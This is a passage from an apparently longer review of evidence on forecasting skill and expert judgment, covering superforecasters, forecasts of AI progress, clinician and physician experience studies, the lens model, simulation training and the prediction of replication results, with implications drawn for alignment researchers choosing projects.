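| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams did better than individuals in all three periods. Training had a smaller effect, which in this breakdown was statistically significant only in the middle weeks. The comparison may understate the effect of training, since some of the "untrained" group had received the other kind of training a year earlier.

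### Skill, luck and the superforecasters

The superforecasters in the last row were the 60 people with the best first-year scores, about the top 2%. The project put them in five elite teams for the second year.

Some of them could have been lucky. One question in the first year was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such deaths had occurred over four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although the teams' reasoning may well have been better.

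*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the top scorers from the first year of a forecasting tournament beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, with no sign of regression to the mean. This happened two years in a row. If the first-year ranking had been all luck, the top scorers would have fallen back to the average.

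That rules out pure luck, but the complete absence of regression to the mean is also suspicious, because even skilled forecasters should slip back a little. Suppose that half of the variation in first-year scores came from lasting skill. Forecasters who scored two standard deviations above average would then score about one above average the next year, if nothing else changed. If they scored two above again, something new must have made up the difference.

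The project moved all the top scorers into elite teams, which gave them excellent teammates and the flattering title of superforecaster. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in the ordinary teams. Since none of them stayed in ordinary teams, nobody knows how they would have done there. Keeping a random half of them in ordinary teams would have separated the effect of choosing good forecasters from the effect of grouping them.

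In the middle weeks, training improved scores by 0.03 for individuals and 0.04 for teams, and because forecasters were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to say that training caused the improvement. Superforecasters scored 0.09 better than trained teams, but that gap combines earlier skill, better teammates and much more work. An organisation that copied the whole arrangement could hope for a similar result, but it could not expect an hour's lesson alone to turn its average employee into a superforecaster.

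*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) provides further evidence that people differ in lasting ways. Across more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted who would do well, but these traits are a poor substitute for a track record. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, ability tests, measures of motivation, training and the number of forecasts per question together explained only 10–20% of the variation in accuracy.

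Forecasters in a tournament also build a track record much faster than alignment researchers do. The average participant answered 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, while a researcher makes perhaps fifteen project choices in five years.

### How forecasters have done on questions about AI

Alignment researchers often choose problems based on what they expect AI systems to be able to do in a few years, so it matters whether forecasting skill extends to AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants tried to persuade one another and answered questions about both the near and distant future.

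By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

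| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Scored as single forecasts, their probabilities for the Olympiad result would give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. But the four rows are not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got them all wrong.

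The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Skill with probabilities may therefore make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on average, but not in a field that is changing unusually fast.

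An earlier contest had a similar result. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This suggests that people who understand a field may learn more from the same feedback, although one year-to-year comparison from one contest is weak evidence.

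*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which began in 2025. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

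By spring 2026, the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups predicted that AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

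Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer. The experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd, a member of the panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

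Not all forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming benchmark and about 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion.

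Most of these respondents expected rapid progress, so a year of it could have made them look more skilful than they were. Epoch AI found little sign of this across the whole survey, since people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Even so, a record from one period of rapid change can't show whether a forecaster would notice a slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system now ranks above superforecasters, even on questions about one-off events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, partly because professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had kept a large lead over AI. That lead has since almost disappeared. It was about 20 points per question in the second quarter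 of 2025, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who is bad at estimating probabilities may soon be able to get good estimates from an AI system.

### Which parts of research judgment forecasting resembles

Researchers often forecast whether a method will beat the current best one, whether a result will hold in a larger model, or whether a project will be finished by June. They also decide how far to change their minds when the evidence comes in. These are mostly tactical judgments, and the tournaments give good reason to think that a short lesson would improve them, especially if researchers wrote down their probabilities and scored them. However, the Good Judgment Project did not test whether the lesson would carry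 over from world politics to experiments.

Tournament forecasters answer questions that someone else has written, each with a closing date and a clear rule for deciding the answer. They can skip questions, but unlike researchers, they don't have to work out what is worth asking and then design an experiment that can answer it. A person could be excellent at predicting the results of other people's experiments without ever thinking of a good experiment themselves.

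To decide whether to do a project, a researcher has to judge how much its success would be worth as well as how likely it is. Suppose a researcher correctly gives one project an 80% chance of working and another 10%. If both need the same resources, the second is the better choice if its success would be worth more than eight times as much. No tournament scores that judgment of value, and in alignment people can disagree about it long after both projects are over.

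Strategic choices also depend on events further in the future than these tournaments cover. No question in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open longer than 418 days. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Accurate short-term forecasters may still be better at judging such risks, since no one yet knows which estimates are right. But they disagree with one another, so a research funder who wanted to follow them would still not know which long-term view to adopt.

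## Studies of professionals who rarely learn whether they were right

Most professionals never get anything like a tournament score. A therapist seldom learns how a patient would have done with different treatment, just as an alignment researcher seldom learns how a rejected project would have turned out. Studies of these professions give some idea of how much people learn from long experience when feedback is poor.

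Psychologists long disagreed about what these studies meant. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives a shared account of when to trust an experienced person's intuition.

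### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the memory supplies an answer. This produces skilled judgment only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next, and if people have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

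Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases in detail, the nurses described a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had seen many sick babies and usually found out soon whether they had been right.

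Stock trading fails the first condition. If public information contained a useful cue about a share's future price, other traders would already have acted on it and moved the price, so traders can't learn such cues through practice. But an environment can be regular and still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets pay off over time and players can learn to recognise them.

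The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that a kind environment gives people accurate and reliable feedback, while a wicked one gives them biased feedback or none. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and became more confident in his intuition with each new case.

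Judgments about research can also be self-fulfilling. If an influential researcher predicts that a direction will produce little, funders and students may avoid it, and the lack of results will then seem to confirm the prediction.

### Which professions develop expertise

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had studied experts in fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarise where Shanteau found good and poor performance.

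| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

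People in the first row tend to deal with predictable outcomes, have plenty of experience and good feedback, and judge things that don't change while they study them. Physicists and mathematicians are in that row, but this is less encouraging for alignment researchers than it might seem, because the list doesn't separate solving problems from choosing them, and a physicist can be excellent at the first without being good at the second.

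Kahneman and Klein suspect that most professions belong in the third row, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Success at the first task can make the analyst confident about the second. Kahneman thinks this happens especially when people get ample feedback on short-term judgments but delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones.

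Tactical and strategic judgment in alignment differ in the same way. A researcher whose experiments usually work has good evidence of tactical skill and might take it as evidence of strategic skill too. Nanda's view that research taste is a fairly general ability would partly justify this inference, but fractionated expertise is a reason to want evidence of each skill.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

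Weather forecasters get feedback about as good as that of any profession that predicts the future, because they answer much the same question every day and see the outcome the next. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were very well calibrated. Practice wasn't the only reason, since the forecasters also had statistical guidance to start from. They do less well with hail, which is rarer and gives them fewer chances to learn.

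Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked doctors for similar probabilities in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981). The doctors examined patients with coughs and, before seeing an X-ray, estimated the chance that each had pneumonia. Of the patients they gave a nearly 90% chance, only about 20% had it. Doctors have good reasons to take a possible pneumonia seriously, which may have pushed their estimates up, but a weather forecaster who overestimated the chance of rain this much would find out within weeks.

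Political experts have a harder task and get less feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who followed the subject in the news. Both groups did better than undergraduates, but simple formulas that extended past trends were more accurate than all three groups. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

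Knowledge therefore improved accuracy only up to the level of someone with a general education in politics. Thinking style mattered more. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends too much on accidents. They illustrate this by asking how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. The later success of the Good Judgment Project is consistent with their conclusion, since its questions closed within about a year. It shows that a subject can be predictable over months even if it is unpredictable over decades. Nobody knows how predictable the value of an alignment agenda is. If that value depends mostly on accidents of how AI develops, neither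 experience nor training will make anyone good at choosing an agenda.

### Therapists and doctors who gain experience

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of whether mental health clinicians judge more accurately as they gain education and experience. Across 4,607 clinicians, the more experienced ones were more accurate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Spengler and Lois Pilipis (2015) extended the analysis to research published up to 2010 and found a difference of about 0.15. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 54% of the time.

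Most of these studies compared people who already had some training, so they may miss the period when people learn most. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot, and found a gap of 1.71 standard deviations, one of the largest in the analysis. Vollmer, Spada and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, tested 100 people at five stages, from new psychology students to therapists with more than ten years of practice. Knowledge and skill at planning treatment rose up to the postgraduate trainee stage but were lower among the experienced therapists. The therapists had studied earlier, so they may never have known what the trainees knew.

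Following the same people over time avoids this problem. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) studied 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at the counselling centre of a large American university. Before every session, patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The centre assigned patients mainly to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists didn't systematically get the hardest cases.

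The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But the average improvement fell by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience, equivalent to one fewer success per 148 patients. The decline remained after Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted and how many patients the therapist was seeing. This decline is too small to matter much in practice. The important result is that therapists didn't improve, though they were followed for nearly five years on average and some for almost eighteen.

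A separate line fitted to each therapist's results sloped upward for 39% of them. About half the lines would slope upward if no therapist changed, and half the therapists had 19 or fewer patients in the data, so 39% isn't the share who learned from experience. The fuller statistical model found real differences in how therapists changed over time, but these explained almost none of the variation in how patients fared. The one measurable benefit of experience was that slightly fewer patients left after only one or two sessions.

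Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study and also found largely no association between experience and results.

Goldberg and colleagues' therapists could see their patients' scores at any time, so a lack of outcome feedback can't fully explain why they didn't improve. They could tell from the scores whether a patient was getting better, but not whether the therapy was responsible or what would have worked better. They could also use the scores as they liked, or ignore them. In a second study from 2016, by Goldberg, Robbin Babins-Wagner and others, therapists at an agency with a clearer system for giving informative feedback did improve somewhat with experience. This comparison is weak evidence because the two clinics differed in other ways, but it suggests that how people use feedback matters as well as how much they get.

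The evidence on physicians has shifted. In *Systematic review* (2005), Choudhry and colleagues collected research on how medical knowledge and quality of care vary with age and years in practice. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered studies published since then. Each review counted how many evaluations found better or worse performance with experience, including those in which only some outcomes changed.

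| Association with more experience | Published 1966–2004 (62 evaluations) | Published 2004–2020 (63 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all outcomes | 73% | 22% |
| No association | 21% | 35% |
| Better on some or all outcomes | 3% | 43% |
| Better at first, then worse | 3% | – |

In 32 of the 62 earlier evaluations, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. Only one found that they did better on every outcome. The later review found no clear link between experience and overall quality. The table doesn't prove that doctors have started to learn from experience, because the reviews included different studies and counted results without weighing effect sizes. Both sets of studies also mostly compare older doctors with younger ones, and an older doctor may follow outdated guidelines without having poor judgment. Alignment researchers could also rely on outdated knowledge,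 because AI systems change much faster than medicine.

The later review did find one consistent benefit of experience, which was safer care, especially in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies covering more than seven million patients. Its results were mixed, but patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of non-surgical care gave some evidence that younger physicians' patients did better. Feedback could explain the difference. A surgeon often sees bleeding within minutes and an infection within days, while a physician who prescribes the second-best drug may never find out. However, the pattern itself is uncertain because Heybati and colleagues rated most of the studies as having a moderate or severe risk of bias.

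### Confidence without accuracy

Goldberg and colleagues contrast their results with David Orlinsky and Michael Rønnestad's survey of more than 4,000 therapists over twenty years. Most of the therapists felt they kept developing throughout their careers, and those with at least fifteen years of practice were more likely than their juniors to feel effective. The two studies covered different therapists, so some of those surveyed may really have improved. But Goldberg and colleagues also cite research showing that therapists overestimate their own effectiveness and often don't notice when treatment is failing.

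Kahneman had a similar experience in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his sense of understanding the next candidate remained just as strong. He called this the illusion of validity.

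More confident clinicians still tend to be slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in their judgments, and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. This was higher than many psychologists had assumed, and may be an underestimate, because small studies with low or negative correlations were more likely to be published. But at 0.15, the more confident of two clinicians would be the more accurate only about 55% of the time.

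Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Weak evidence that repeats the same point can therefore make them overconfident. An alignment researcher who hears the same argument for an agenda from five colleagues might feel that the case is strong, although all five may have got it from one paper.

Technical knowledge doesn't prevent this sort of error. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and experts on research methods, including two textbook authors, how many participants they would use in various studies. They relied on intuition and chose poorly, although a calculation using rules they knew well would have prevented the mistakes. Choosing a sample size is a routine research decision, so this result applies to research judgment more directly than the clinical studies do.

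Klein's premortem is one quick precaution. Before a project begins, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. It can't show which doubts are justified, but it may stop a team from treating its members' agreement as evidence.

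### Deliberate practice

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that years of experience are a poor measure of practice. In a 1993 study of violinists at a Berlin music academy, he and his colleagues estimated that the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with about 5,300 hours for good students and about 3,400 for future music teachers. He attributed expert performance mainly to deliberate practice, which he defined as exercises just beyond a person's current ability, usually designed by a teacher, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. By this standard, a therapist who has seen patients for twenty years may have done very little deliberate practice.

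*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested the theory by combining studies that measured both practice and performance. Practice accounted for about 25% of the differences in performance in games and about 20% in music and sport, but about 5% in education and 1% or less in the professions. It also mattered more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

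Ericsson replied that, instead of deliberate practice, many of the studies had measured group lessons, competitions, work experience or study that no teacher had designed. In a 2019 paper with Kyle Harwell, he kept only studies that fitted his original definition and found that practice explained a much larger share of the differences in performance. His critics objected that he had used the term more loosely in earlier work, and that even by his own figures, talent and other causes could explain some of the differences.

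The low figure for the professions therefore doesn't show that proper practice would fail there. Few professionals do the practice Ericsson described, and researchers have measured it poorly. But that practice requires immediate feedback, so on his account people can practise tactical judgment much more easily than strategic judgment.

### How the lens model separates skill from luck

A judge's predictions can be poor because the task is unpredictable, because the judge relies on the wrong cues, or because the judge applies the right cues inconsistently. The lens model, developed from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these causes.

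Suppose a funder predicts how successful research projects will be from three cues: the strength of the early results, the team's experience and how much similar work exists. When the outcomes are known, an analyst fits one formula that predicts the outcomes from the cues and another that predicts the funder's judgments from the same cues. Three correlations then describe the funder's performance:

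- $G$ is the match between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the funder gives the cues the right relative weights.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the real outcomes, and measures how predictable the environment is.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the funder's judgments, and measures how consistently the funder uses the cues.

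The funder's accuracy $r_a$, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The second term covers anything useful the funder knows that the formulas leave out. $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and outcomes that the formulas can't explain. If the funder has no such knowledge, $C$ is zero and accuracy is $G \times R_e \times R_s$.

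The table shows how a funder's accuracy changes when one or more of these numbers improves, starting from fairly good weights (0.8), moderate consistency (0.7) and an environment that is hard to predict (0.4). The last column gives the chance that the funder would pick the better of two random projects, if judgments and outcomes both follow a bell curve.

| Case | $G$ | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | Accuracy | Picks the better project |
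|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original funder | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Perfect consistency | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Perfect consistency and weights | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Original funder, more predictable environment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 65% |

Perfect consistency raises accuracy by almost half, but only to 0.32. A funder with perfect weights and consistency would still be less accurate than the original funder working in a more predictable environment, so a poor record doesn't always mean poor judgment. The original funder's skill would also be hard to detect. Distinguishing someone who is right 57% of the time from chance would take about 375 choices, by the same formula that gave 194 for someone who is right 60% of the time.

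Professionals' judgments are often inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician used the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. They included the clinicians' mistaken weights along with the good ones, so their advantage came from applying the same weights every time.

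Formulas fitted to real outcomes do well for the same reason. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. But building such a formula requires a reliable measure of success and many similar past cases, which alignment researchers don't have for strategic choices.

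Consistency is easier to improve because a funder can do it without knowing how projects turned out. The funder can answer the same questions about every proposal, judge some proposals twice without looking at the first judgment, or average several people's scores. These steps help the funder apply its existing policy more consistently, but they don't show whether the policy is good.

It might also suppress valuable knowledge. If $C$ in the first row were 0.3 instead of zero, the second term would add about 0.20 and bring accuracy to 0.42. Replacing this funder with a perfectly consistent formula would then lower accuracy to 0.32. The nurses who noticed signs of infection that weren't in the literature had this kind of knowledge, and an experienced researcher may have it too. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that accuracy varies greatly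 between professions, and that analyses underestimate it unless they correct for flaws in how studies measure it.

### Two kinds of feedback

The lens model also helps explain why people learn so little from outcomes alone. When $R_e$ is 0.4, the cues account for 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in outcomes. The other 84% looks like noise to someone who has only those cues. A funder who changes approach after every surprise will mostly be responding to noise and become less consistent.

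An alternative is to tell people how the cues relate to outcomes. The funder might learn that strong early results predicted success across 200 past projects and that the team's experience hardly mattered, instead of hearing only that one project failed. Psychologists call this task information. In *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* (1989), William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed experiments on task information and on feedback about how learners were weighting the cues, and concluded that task information was responsible for most of the improvement. Outcome feedback alone often did little in tasks where chance played a large part.

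Natalia Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion in *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis of lens model research on 249 tasks from 86 articles. In the studies of learning, information about the task was the most effective feedback. Many of these experiments used artificial tasks with a few numerical cues, while researchers on real projects aren't given a list of the cues that matter. But the results fit those of the Good Judgment Project, where a lesson on reference classes and other principles helped more than another season of scores.

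Task information has to come from somebody who has studied many outcomes. A laboratory could supply it for tactical judgment by using its records to work out, for example, how often an improvement in a small model persists in a larger one. New researchers could then learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take them years. Nobody has comparable records for alignment agendas.

### Simulated cases and expert answers

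People who rarely see real outcomes can practise on cases that others have prepared. In medicine, trainees practise on mannequins, computer simulations and actors who play patients. David Cook and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, combined 609 studies of training with simulators and similar equipment. Compared with no training, simulation improved knowledge by about 1.2 standard deviations and results for real patients by about 0.5. The patient results are more impressive because they show that skills carried over to real work, though any extra teaching would probably have produced some of the benefit.

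A research version could use finished projects. The learner would see what the original team knew at some point, choose the next experiment, and then find out what happened when the team ran it. Learners could work through dozens of decisions in the time one real project takes. The cases would have to include failures, since anyone who practised only on published successes would learn to expect most ideas to work. Learners who chose differently from the team could find out the result only if the team had also tried that option.

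Medical simulations work because their designers know the right treatment. ShadowBox, a training method that Klein developed from an idea by the New York fire officer Neil Hintze, is for situations where there may be no known right answer. Learners read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank options, such as what to do next or which information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what they missed. Learners don't need to meet the experts, so a few experienced people can train many others. Some alignment mentors use a similar exercise in which learners try to predict the mentor's answer.

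In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016), Klein and Joseph Borders report that military trainees who used the method matched the experts' rankings more closely than an untrained comparison group did. This shows that people can learn in a short time to think more like a given panel. The score measures agreement with experts, not success, so whether trainees make better decisions depends on the quality of the panel's judgment.

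The lens model shows which of the experts' errors a learner would pick up. Suppose every expert on the panel judges like the original funder in the table. If they all weight the cues the same way but differ in their inconsistencies, averaging their rankings cancels much of the inconsistency. A learner who matched the average of a large panel could reach an accuracy of about 0.32, better than any single expert. But the average would keep the experts' shared mistakes about the weights, so even a learner who agreed with it perfectly would not reach 0.40. A learner who began with better weights than the panel would lose that advantage, and the loss would count as progress in the training.

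Klein's tradition of research usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein think this is good enough to separate highly competent people from mediocre ones in jobs such as firefighting, where colleagues can see how far a fire spread. But the doctor who spread typhoid would also have been an obvious choice, since his predictions kept coming true, and students would have learned his method of examining tongues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, are more wary of relying on credentials and reputation, and note that some definitions of expertise require reproducibly superior performance.

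For tactical exercises, organisers can meet that stricter standard by checking the experts' choices against results before using them as answers. For strategic exercises, the panel's reputation may be all they have. Written reasons are then more useful than rankings, because a learner can examine an argument and reject it, and open disagreement among panel members at least shows which questions are unsettled. Beginners will probably still benefit, since they have the most to learn from people who know the field. An experienced researcher with an unusual view is more at risk, because they may be right where the panel is wrong and get a low score for it.

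## Tests of how well researchers predict the results of studies

Tournament scoring also works for research. People predict the result of a study, and someone compares their predictions with what happened. Predicting study results is closer to a researcher's daily work than predicting world events, because deciding whether to run an experiment usually involves guessing how it will turn out.

### Predicting an experiment on motivation

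DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, could predict the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, which differed only in how they motivated people. Some workers earned a few cents per 100 points, some earned money for charity, and some got no reward but were told how well others had done. The academics saw the results for three rates of pay and then predicted the average score in the other 15 versions. PhD students, undergraduates, business students and online workers also predicted the scores in those 15 versions.

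The average of the academics' forecasts missed the true scores by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score, and correlated with them at 0.77. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and the group average was more accurate than 96% of them. On a typical question, 37% of the academics came closer than the group average did, but they were different people each time.

DellaVigna and Pope also worked out how accurate smaller groups would have been. A simple formula roughly reproduces their figures. If forecasters share an error of size $S$ and each adds an independent error of size $I$, the average of $N$ forecasts has an error of about

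$$E_N \approx \sqrt{S^2 + \frac{I^2}{N}}$$

Setting $S$ to 95 and $I$ to 139 makes the formula match the errors for one person and for a group of five. It then predicts the errors for larger groups fairly well.

| Forecasts averaged | Actual error (points) | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 | 100 |
| 208 | 93 | 96 |

Averaging five people's forecasts gives nearly three quarters of the possible benefit. Going beyond twenty people adds almost nothing, because the errors that remain are ones they share. For example, the academics as a group were off by more than 200 points on a version with very low pay, and asking more of them would not have helped. An alignment team that wants a better guess about an experiment's result should therefore ask about five people separately, preferably people who don't all rely on the same papers.

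### Predicting which findings will replicate

Psychologists and economists have repeated many published experiments to see whether the results hold up. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on 44 of these replications in psychology. Each participant got $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 70 cents implied about a 70% chance of replication. Before trading, participants also gave their own probabilities in a survey.

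If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 replications that were finished in time, or 71%. The average survey answer was right 58% of the time. But 25 of the 41 replications failed, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time.

In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues combined this project with three later ones. In one of them, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The last column of the table shows the score for always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

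| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Always the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

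Researchers as a group can tell strong findings from weak ones to some extent, but they were too optimistic in these prediction markets. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, and 49% did. Predictions of failure were correct about 90% of the time, but predictions of success were correct only about two thirds of the time.

Much of this skill may come from looking at the original study's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of findings with higher p-values. Someone who used only this threshold to predict replication would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the prediction markets were.

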